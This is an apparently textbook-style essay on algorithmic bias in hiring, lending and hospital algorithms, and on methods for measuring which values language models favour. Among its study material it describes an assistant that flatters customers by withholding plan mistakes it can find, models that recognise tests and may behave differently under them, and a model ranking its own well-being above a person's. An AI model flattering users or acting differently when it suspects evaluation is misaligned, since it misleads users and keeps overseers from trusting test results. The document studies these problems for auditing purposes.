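The hiring model that marks down applicants from a poor district shows algorithmic bias, the standard example of a value (strictly, a disvalue) that nobody intended. Developers seldom want a biased system, so their intentions are rarely in dispute. Most people agree that bias is bad, and many countries forbid discrimination by race or sex. Bias is also fairly easy to measure, since an investigator can compare how a system treats two groups.

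### Error and unfairness

Statisticians use the word "bias" without any moral meaning. An estimate is biased if it tends to miss the truth in the same direction. Writing ŷ for the estimate, y for the true quantity and E for the average over many cases,

bias = E[ŷ − y].

A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms is biased in this sense but wrongs nobody. Williams (2024), in *Disabling AI*, uses the term more loosely to mean a tendency towards a certain point of view, which becomes a problem when it serves an unexamined prejudice.

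Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) uses "bias" only for a moral wrong. It defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A credit program that gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames is biased by this definition, but one that turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is not, because a lender has good reason to avoid them. Stoyanovich (2024) still assigns the paper to data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*.

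Both parts of the definition matter. If a random fault corrupts the record of one applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, she suffers an injustice, but the fault is not systematic because it could have affected anyone. The US Patriot missiles used in the Gulf War did have a systematic fault. The longer a Patriot system ran continuously, the less accurately it predicted where an incoming missile would be, and at least 28 Americans died as a result. Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count this as bias, because it involved no unfairness.

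The hospital algorithm's scores predicted cost with little statistical bias, but as measures of illness they were too low for Black patients. Whether a score is statistically biased therefore depends on what people take it to measure, and they have to decide that by asking what the score is for.

### Three sources of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems from banking, medicine, law and other fields, and sorted the biases they found by source.

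Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, or from the prejudices of a client or designer. "Bias in Computer Systems" gives the example of a loan-advice program that marks down applicants who live in poor neighbourhoods. In a learning system, this bias mostly enters through the data and the labels. The hiring company's past decisions favoured the rich district before anyone trained a model on them.

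Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from attempts to put human matters into a form a computer can handle. In the 1980s, many American travel agents booked flights through two systems owned by American Airlines and United Airlines. The systems ranked journeys higher if a single airline flew every leg, which moved foreign airlines without domestic American flights down the list. Each screen showed only two to five options, and agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen, so a small disadvantage in the ranking could lose an airline a lot of business. Developers of a learning system risk technical bias when they choose a label, write the training objective or design the display. The hiring software's failure to read one font is also an example of technical bias.

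Emergent bias arises only after release, when the users, their values or the state of knowledge change. A booking system built for domestic airlines might treat them all fairly but become unfair when its owner adds international ones. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that machine learning can also lead a system to adapt in ways that disembody its values, so bias might emerge even if the users stay the same.

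One bias can have several sources. The hospital algorithm's bias was partly pre-existing, because Black patients already received less care, and partly technical, because its developers used cost to measure need. It could also have been emergent if an insurer had built the same model to plan its budget, which requires accurate cost predictions, and a hospital had later used the scores to assign nurses. The parameters would be the same in both places, but only the hospital's use would be unfair. The real developers cannot claim that the bias arose this way, because predicting health needs was their stated goal from the start.

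### The patient-selection study

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm from a class of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can seldom study such tools in detail, but this team worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, as well as records of what later happened to the patients. Their sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

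Black patients were sicker, on average, than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the two groups had similar costs in the following year, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score.

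The scores could predict costs accurately and still understate Black patients' illness, because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The study could not establish why, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest obstacles such as transport and competing demands on poorer patients' time, as well as mistrust and discrimination in dealings between patients and doctors.

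To see how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a program without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which could not have been known in advance, so the second figure does not show what a repaired algorithm would achieve.

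In a more realistic test, the team trained three new models that differed only in their labels, using the hospital's own data, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
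| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected by chronic conditions accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of the illness among its patients, so the choice of label depended on whether the program was supposed to reduce spending or illness.

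Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

The team then took its findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, and left the rest of the procedure as it was. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of

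1 − 7,758 / 48,772 ≈ 0.84.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives the reduction as 86 per cent, but the study's own counts work out to 84 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues kept working with the manufacturer without pay, hoping to introduce a better label in a later version. The 84 per cent figure comes from a test on the manufacturer's records and does not measure how many hospitals adopted the new label or how many more Black patients were enrolled because of it.

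### Accurate predictions, unequal places

A made-up hospital shows why more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem. It has two groups of patients, A and B, with 100 patients in each group at every illness level from 1 to 10. Care costs 1,000 per level in group A and only 800 in group B, because patients in group B receive less of it. A model predicts all of these costs perfectly, and the hospital selects everyone with a predicted cost of 8,000 or more. For a patient at illness level L, this means

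group A: 1,000 · L ≥ 8,000, so L ≥ 8, which selects 300 patients;

group B: 800 · L ≥ 8,000, so L ≥ 10, which selects 100 patients.

If the hospital instead selects everyone at illness level 8 or higher, it takes 300 patients from each group, filling 600 places rather than 400. Selecting by illness would be fairer even with only 400 places. The hospital would then take everyone at levels 9 and 10, which is 200 patients from each group, so Group B would get half the places instead of a quarter.

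An inspector who compared predicted costs with actual costs would not find a single error. In fact, a worse model would be fairer. Suppose a model knows each patient's illness level but cannot tell the groups apart. Its best prediction is the average cost, 900 · L, and a cut-off of 8,000 then selects levels 9 and 10 from both groups. But the prediction is wrong by 100 · L for every patient, so the average squared error is

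100² · (1² + 2² + … + 10²) / 10 = 385,000.

Training would push this model towards any input that reveals a patient's group, because using it could reduce the error to zero. The developers of the real algorithm left out race but included each patient's past costs, which already reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

### Audits of hiring and lending models

Since 2019, much of the concern about bias has shifted to language models that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over its screening algorithms. The claimants allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, but the ruling left the court to decide later whether it occurred. New York City has required bias audits of automated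 hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk.

The usual method of auditing comes from economics. Researchers write pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a Black applicant in one and a White applicant in the other. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of applications for each, and asked 14 language models whether to call each applicant, yes or no. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in favour of White names was therefore

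(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. The other 13 models all dated from 2024 or later. Four showed no significant gap, and nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of these nine results were not significant after correction for the number of models. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

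Gao and colleagues think post-training probably reversed the bias, and they consider a preference in either direction unfair. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence from before 2024 comes from a single model.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 fictional profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 different pairs of first and last names. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four of them together. Of the 36 planned comparisons, about two would look significant by chance at the 5% level. After correction for this, none was significant. Profiles with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale.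 In the rankings, being first on the list mattered about as much as race or sex.

An audit that finds no bias means little if it could not have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see if their method would find them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but disparities of 0.10 or less were hard to tell from zero. An earlier study had found a penalty in charitable aid, and they could rule out one that large in the hiring rankings, but not in lending or triage. They also found that models usually recognise an obvious test, so such a test may not show how they treat real applicants. When asked what a request was for, the models described an obvious test as one of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality.

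Early results from mortgage lending are similar. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of fictional applications. It approved 27.27 per cent of those with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names, a difference of two applications. The model did take the contents of the applications into account, since it approved more of the applicants with high credit scores. Tripathy and Buckmann nevertheless argue that equal decisions do not prove that a model is unbiased.

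Audits that mention race or sex outright have found larger differences. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on six models, among them Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, that acted as recruiters. Job adverts with "agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Coded wording that hints at who is unwelcome had a larger effect on non-White candidates, between 0.646 and 0.758. These figures measure how consistently the scores differed, not by how much. The main cause was the explicit label stating each candidate's group.

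*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that a language model recommended different mortgage rates by race in 51 per cent of cases when the prompt was simple, and in fewer cases when the prompt included more data on the applicant. The 51 per cent includes differences of any size, so a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point counts the same as a gap of a whole point.

These results do not contradict those of the name audits. A name is a weaker signal of race than a label, and a model given little other information about an applicant may rely more on the label. Real applications seldom state the applicant's race, so the name audits are more realistic, but they may miss prejudice triggered by other signals, such as dialect.

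Audits that use fictional applicants also cannot compare a lender's predictions with what happened, because there are no repayments to observe. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison using data on 79,251 personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. The lender used a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model. If it had priced risk correctly, it should have earned about the same return from each group. It earned 7.7 per cent a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent, and loans to women 9.1 per cent.

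Black borrowers and men therefore paid too little for the risk they posed, though not necessarily lower rates than other people. Coots and colleagues found that these borrowers were among the riskiest and that the lender was aiming for higher returns from them, so a willingness to accept lower returns from safer groups does not explain the gap in returns. They traced the gap to a model that underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The findings on race rely on the platform's estimates from names and addresses, because the lender could not legally ask about race. The comparison of returns also cannot show whether the lender was right to turn people down, because those people have no repayments to examine.

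Both this lender and the hospital algorithm's developers left race out of the model. Both models were still biased, the lender's in favour of Black people and the hospital's against them. An auditor should therefore test for a gap in both directions.

### The hospital algorithm under the rival accounts

On Van de Poel's account, the original hospital algorithm did not embody unfairness, because nobody designed it to be unfair. It did not embody equal care either. Leaving out race may have been an attempt to provide it, but equally sick patients still had unequal chances of a place, so the algorithm fails the use question. Once the manufacturer had confirmed the harm, it was obliged to redesign the algorithm. Changing the label for the sake of equal care would fulfil at least part of that obligation, and the new version would have a much better claim to embody equal care, even though 16 per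 cent of the excess remained.

Klenk's affordance account implies that the original algorithm embodied a disvalue, because at the cut-off it gave White patients with an average of 3.8 chronic conditions the same access to a nurse as Black patients with an average of 4.8. However, an investigator would need medical records to reach this verdict, and few outsiders can obtain them. If affordances vary in strength, the disvalue was strongest at the 97th percentile, where enrolment was automatic, and weaker where a doctor still had to decide.

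The theory of selected functions does not imply that the algorithm is unfair by design. Training on costs favours a model that gives group B lower scores, as the made-up hospital shows, so the gap was not an accidental by-product. But training selected the gap because it helped predict costs, not because it was unfair. The same is true of the hiring model's postcode penalty.

Many writers on bias use "embody" and "embed" more loosely than any of these accounts. Friedman and Nissenbaum write of systems that embody pre-existing biases, and add that such biases can enter unconsciously and despite the best intentions. Williams discusses the cost proxy under the heading of capitalist and classist values embedded in AI. In this looser sense, an unquestioned assumption is enough for a value to count as embedded. This usage draws attention to the whole industry's treatment of spending as a sign of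 need, which Van de Poel's verdict on a single algorithm leaves out. However, people with very different values can share the empirical belief that sicker patients cost more. Writers on bias who describe a value as embedded may not be making any claim about what the designers intended.

### What bias does not represent well

Bias is an unusually convenient case to study because it has a known comparison group. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black patients with White patients and check the scores against diagnoses. The name audits compare each application with a copy under a different name. The target is also obvious, since equal cases should show a gap of zero, although measures of fairness can conflict over which cases are equal.

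Many learned values have no such comparison group. Suppose a language model flatters everyone who asks its opinion of a business plan. The usual kind of audit, which changes the name on the plan, would find no gap. To find the fault, an auditor would have to know how good the plans were and how much encouragement their writers should get, and reasonable people disagree about how much encouragement is right. A recommender that misleads all its users equally is even harder to test, because the natural comparison is with people who do not use it, and they probably differ from its users in many other ways. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition excludes such harms for the same reason that it excludes the Patriot missiles.

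The example of bias may also distort our view of whether intention matters. Because discrimination is plainly wrong, a definition under which the hospital algorithm embodied no disvalue can look like an excuse for its makers. By contrast, few of us would credit the developers of the model that comforts people in distress with a kindness they never planned. An account of embodied values should treat intention the same way in both cases, and someone who tests it only on bias will not notice if it doesn't.

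## Measuring which values a trained model favours

An audit that changes only the name on an application cannot detect a model that flatters everyone. Suppose a bank gives its small-business customers an assistant that comments on their business plans, and some of the staff suspect that it praises bad ones. They want to know which of two values the assistant favours when they conflict: honesty about a plan's faults, or encouragement. The design records will not help, because nobody planned how the assistant should settle this conflict. The bank has to measure the assistant's value disposition, which takes six steps:

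1. Name the value, and decide in advance what behaviour would show that the model favours or neglects it.
2. Build choices in which serving the value means giving up something else.
3. Repeat each choice with different wording and with the options in a different order.
4. Compare the results with a baseline, such as people's answers or those of other models.
5. Check whether the model behaves the same way in real use.
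6. Look inside the model for whatever produces the behaviour.

### Separating dispositions from abilities

If the bank asked the assistant whether it values honesty, the assistant would probably answer yes, but it might still praise a bad plan.

A better test uses plans with a known mistake. Suppose the bank's advisers write 200 plans, each with one serious mistake, such as a café whose rent is higher than its likely sales. They submit the plans while posing as hopeful customers and count how many replies mention the mistake. An omission is evidence of a disposition only if the assistant could have found the mistake, so the advisers submit each plan again in a separate conversation, as a stranger's work, and ask for a list of its mistakes. Suppose the assistant finds the mistake in 180 plans when asked this way, but mentioned it to the hopeful customer in only 80 of them. In the other 100,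 it left out a mistake it was able to find. The 20 plans whose mistake it never found show only a limit of its ability.

The customers have to sound hopeful because the assistant can be honest without disappointing someone who asks for criticism. But the 100 omissions may have occurred because the developers trained the assistant to keep its replies short, and listing the plan's strengths left no room to mention the mistake. The advisers can rule this out if the assistant still omits the mistake when the customer asks for a long reply.

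### Fitting a utility function to choices

The café test measures one conflict between two values. To measure many preferences at once, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options.

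They then looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Since models do not always give the same answer, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If an honest comment had an average utility of 0.6 and a flattering one 0.2, both with a variance of 1, the model would choose the honest comment with a probability of Φ(0.4/√2) ≈ 0.61.

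No such function can represent the choices of a model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle like this. For the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. Utilities have predicted the choices of newer models well too. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

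Consistent choices show that a model ranks outcomes, but not what it bases the ranking on. A model that ranked outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions sound would also choose consistently. To learn whether a model favours honesty, a tester needs pairs of outcomes that differ in honesty and are otherwise as similar as possible.

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. For outcomes that come in quantities, such as N lives saved in country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

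U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

A mild preference can produce a ratio of ten to one when the curve is logarithmic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life if b is higher for Japan by 0.2 · ln 10 ≈ 0.46. With variances of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life with a probability of only Φ(0.46/√2) ≈ 0.63. A tester who reports an exchange rate should therefore also report how often the model made each choice.

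### The effect of order

Suppose the bank shows its assistant two comments on the same plan, an honest one, X, and a flattering one, and asks which it would send. The assistant picks X in 80 per cent of trials when X comes first and in 30 per cent when X comes second. Its average preference for X and the effect of position are

(80 + 30) / 2 = 55 per cent, and

80 − 30 = 50 percentage points.

A tester who always listed X first would conclude that the assistant strongly favours honesty, and one who always listed it second would conclude the opposite. Averaging the two orders is fairer, but the result is only five points from indifference. With 100 trials in each order, the average has a margin of error of about six points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the assistant may have no preference. Distinguishing an average of 55 from 50 would take about 150 trials in each order, but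 100 are already enough to show that position affects the choice.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose between two options pick by position when they are indifferent. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered the sum to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities predict choices better across a wide range of models. This is good evidence that a model can have a meaningful ranking despite position effects.

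The average of 55 per cent is less reassuring for the bank's customers, because if the bank's software always lists the honest comment second, the assistant will send it 30 per cent of the time. The bank should measure both the average and the effect of position, and then either randomise the order in the finished product or test the order it uses.

### Wording and the option of having no preference

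Wording should be varied as well as order. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to rate activities from 0 to 100 in several ways, for example by how much they would enjoy an activity or whether they would choose it for a free day. The benchmark in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) averages a model's answers over sets of paraphrased questions and compares the resulting distribution with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Comparing only averages can mislead. If half of a country thinks abortion is always justifiable and the other half thinks it never is, a model that always gives the middle answer matches the country's average without matching anyone's view.

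In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much such details matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a careless tester could mistake the effect of a formatting choice for a cultural outlook.

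They also tested preferences that models reveal without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the pairs as recruiters might. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. However, asking for reasons changes more than the format. People also sometimes reach a different verdict when they have to justify it, and neither verdict is necessarily random. If a product reasons before it answers, testers should measure the answers it gives after reasoning.

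In their most damaging result, Khan and colleagues again used GPT-4o, this time to compare the value of lives in 11 countries from *Utility Engineering*, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model preferred some countries to others, much as before. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They conclude that such preferences result largely from how the question is asked.

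*Utility Engineering* contains part of an answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of long software logs, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But all of these checks kept the forced choice, so none tests the effect of offering a neutral option. The correlations also cover outcomes as different as receiving a parrot and saving a child from a terminal illness, so they could stay high even if the model's choices between two nationalities changed with every rewording.

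The neutral answer is also inconclusive, because a developer may have trained the model to say that all lives are equal. The model may then give that answer whenever it is available but still treat people differently when it is not. Mazeika and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. Which test format to trust depends on the model's intended use. A program that assigns the last free ambulance has to choose, so forced-choice results are relevant to it. A chatbot that discusses foreign aid can decline to rank countries, so a test without a neutral option exaggerates the problem there.

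### Other models as a baseline

Suppose the bank finds that its assistant withholds a known mistake from 100 out of 180 customers. Whether this is unusual depends on what human advisers and other assistants do with the same plans. Competent human advisers are the better standard for deciding what is acceptable, but other assistants are easier to test in large numbers.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to find weaknesses in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that bring the two values in each pair into conflict. They also made versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. In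 one request, a manager with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed each model's answer on the scale. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the 12 models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. For example, if six models scored 6 and six scored 3, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

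The models also differed consistently by developer. Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" more often than others, Gemini and Grok expressed more "emotional depth", and OpenAI's models expressed more "efficiency and resource optimization". A model's choice between two acceptable values therefore depends partly on who made it. However, Claude 4 Opus, one of the 12 models tested, was also used to identify the values in the answers. Zhang and colleagues' evidence would be stronger if a model from another company had found the same pattern.

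They then checked whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own specification, using three models as judges. In a random sample of requests, the majority of judges found that all five answers broke the specification 1.1 per cent of the time. This rose to 5.1 per cent among requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the specification, such as between a rule to assume that users mean well and a rule to withhold risky information. Any two judges reached the same verdict on between 68 and 77 per cent of answers, and overall agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.42). Some apparent violations may therefore result from how the judges interpreted the specification.

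A comparison between models also cannot reveal a disposition they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so they showed little disagreement. The judges found fault with the refusals only because the specification requires models to present any point of view on request. If every assistant on the market flatters its users, the bank's assistant will look normal beside them. The bank would need to compare it with good human advisers or a written standard to detect the flattery.

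### From preferences to behaviour

Even a stable preference may have no effect outside the test that measured it. Mazeika and colleagues tested for an effect by asking models open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these free-form answers are still stated preferences.

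Zhou and Ackerman instead gave seven models ordinary work, asking them to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt promised an outcome the model had ranked high in earlier forced choices, and the other promised one it had ranked low. Three language models then judged which text was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

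If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The researchers also checked that the test could detect better work. When they added a passage urging the model to make an effort, its texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. These controls make the null result much more convincing, because they show that the tasks and judges were sensitive to quality. A very small effect is still possible, since the interval for the null result extends to 53.6 per cent.

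The models did, however, write worse texts when winning would fund something generally harmful. Those texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for a competition that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. A trained aversion to harm may therefore affect ordinary work, even though a ranking among other outcomes does not. They also describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

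Some of the differences between studies may be due to the type of behaviour they measure. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence at a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. A preference could affect whether a model continues without affecting how well it writes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares standard preference questions with strategic games. Every model gave considerable weight to the environment when answering the questions, but much less when playing the games. The weight on a partner's payoff also fell, while concern about inequality was close to zero in both settings.

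The bank should therefore measure what its assistant does with business plans rather than infer it from the assistant's choices between imaginary outcomes. A forced-choice test is still useful for finding suspicious preferences with little effort, but each preference then needs a separate test on the kind of work the assistant does.

### Values in real conversations

Studying real conversations avoids the problem of artificial questions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 700,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than mainly facts. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify the values that Claude's replies expressed, either openly or through what they recommended. For example, if a user complains about a badly defined job and the reply suggests reshaping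 it, the reply expresses "personal agency".

This produced the 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues later used for their scenarios. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Many values depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" was typical of discussions of disputed events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, mostly when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

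Raw frequencies depend on what people ask as well as on the model. If one company's customers want relationship advice twice as often as another's, "healthy boundaries" will probably appear about twice as often in its records, even if both companies use the same model. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the number of times a value appeared with a subject, O, with the number E expected if value and subject were unrelated:

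r = (O − E) / √(E · (1 − p) · (1 − q)),

where p is the share of cases with that value and q the share with that subject. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations are about relationships and that 100 express "healthy boundaries". By chance, 5 conversations would have both. If 50 do, then r = 45 / √(5 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 20.8, far beyond the value of about 2 that is already unusual for a single comparison.

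Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8 per cent of the time. However, accurate labels can still omit a problem. When the bank's assistant praises the café with the ruinous rent, an extractor might correctly record "encouragement" and "supportiveness", but it would need to work out the café's finances to detect that honesty was missing. The method is therefore much better at finding values that a model expresses than values it fails to express.

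It also doesn't show what a model would have done if the conversation had been different. Users choose their own questions, and a conflict between honesty and encouragement may rarely arise in a form that an observer can recognise. The bank can combine the two approaches by collecting real requests, with customers' permission, and changing one detail at a time. It might keep a customer's plan but remove the sentence saying she has invested her savings. If the assistant then mentions the high rent, the removed sentence had kept it from being honest.

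### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour often has several possible explanations, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and answering. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities the researchers had fitted directly.

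This shows that the activations contain information about the ranking, but not that the model uses it to choose. A thermometer on an office wall may let an observer predict when people will open a window, even if they never look at it. To establish that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral goodness apart from good grammar and from a high price. They wrote 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. For example, they wrote a correct and a garbled sentence about donating a kidney, and did the same for selling fake cancer medicine. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. In GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.58. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model,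 gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children an average grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

A similar pattern appeared when models estimated economic value. The researchers placed an object such as a watch or a clock in a story about a good or a bad deed and asked how much the object was worth. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its ratings of the deed and at only 0.24 with the object's real price.

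To find the cause, Cho and colleagues recorded activations for 48 pairs of sentences that contrasted in moral goodness. They subtracted the average for the bad sentences from the average for the good ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Writing d for this direction, scaled to length 1, and x for the activations at some point in the model, they then changed x to

x′ = x − α · (d · x) · d.

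Setting α = 1 removes the part of x that lies along d, which is called ablation, and setting α = 2 reverses that part. If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and reversal gives (−3, 4).

Ablating the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B made its moral judgements worse, as expected if the model uses that direction to make them, but improved its ratings of grammar and price. The correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on where in the model the researchers intervened. They counted a change only if it was clearly larger than the change in a control task, which was rating the sizes of animals. This is strong evidence that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements.

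The effect did not appear in the ratings of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it would be wrong to assume that every model shows it. The ratings also don't show what any of these models would do in a real task. Anyone who measures values should still watch for the effect. If the bank's advisers ask an assistant to score the finances of a charity and a betting shop, a higher score for the charity may reflect moral approval. To test for this, the advisers should give both plans identical figures and check that the scores match.

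The method also depends on the examples that define a direction. If all the morally good sentences had been longer than the bad ones, the direction would partly represent length. A bank looking for a direction for honesty would need honest and dishonest comments that are equally long, polite and detailed. It would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet rarely provide.

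### When a model recognises a test

Any behavioural measurement can go wrong if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited for bias usually recognised an obvious test, but hardly ever a disguised one. A question that offers two states of the world and permits only "A" or "B" is a very obvious test. A model could behave differently on such questions without any plan to deceive, for example because its training material contains many exam-like questions with careful, approved answers.

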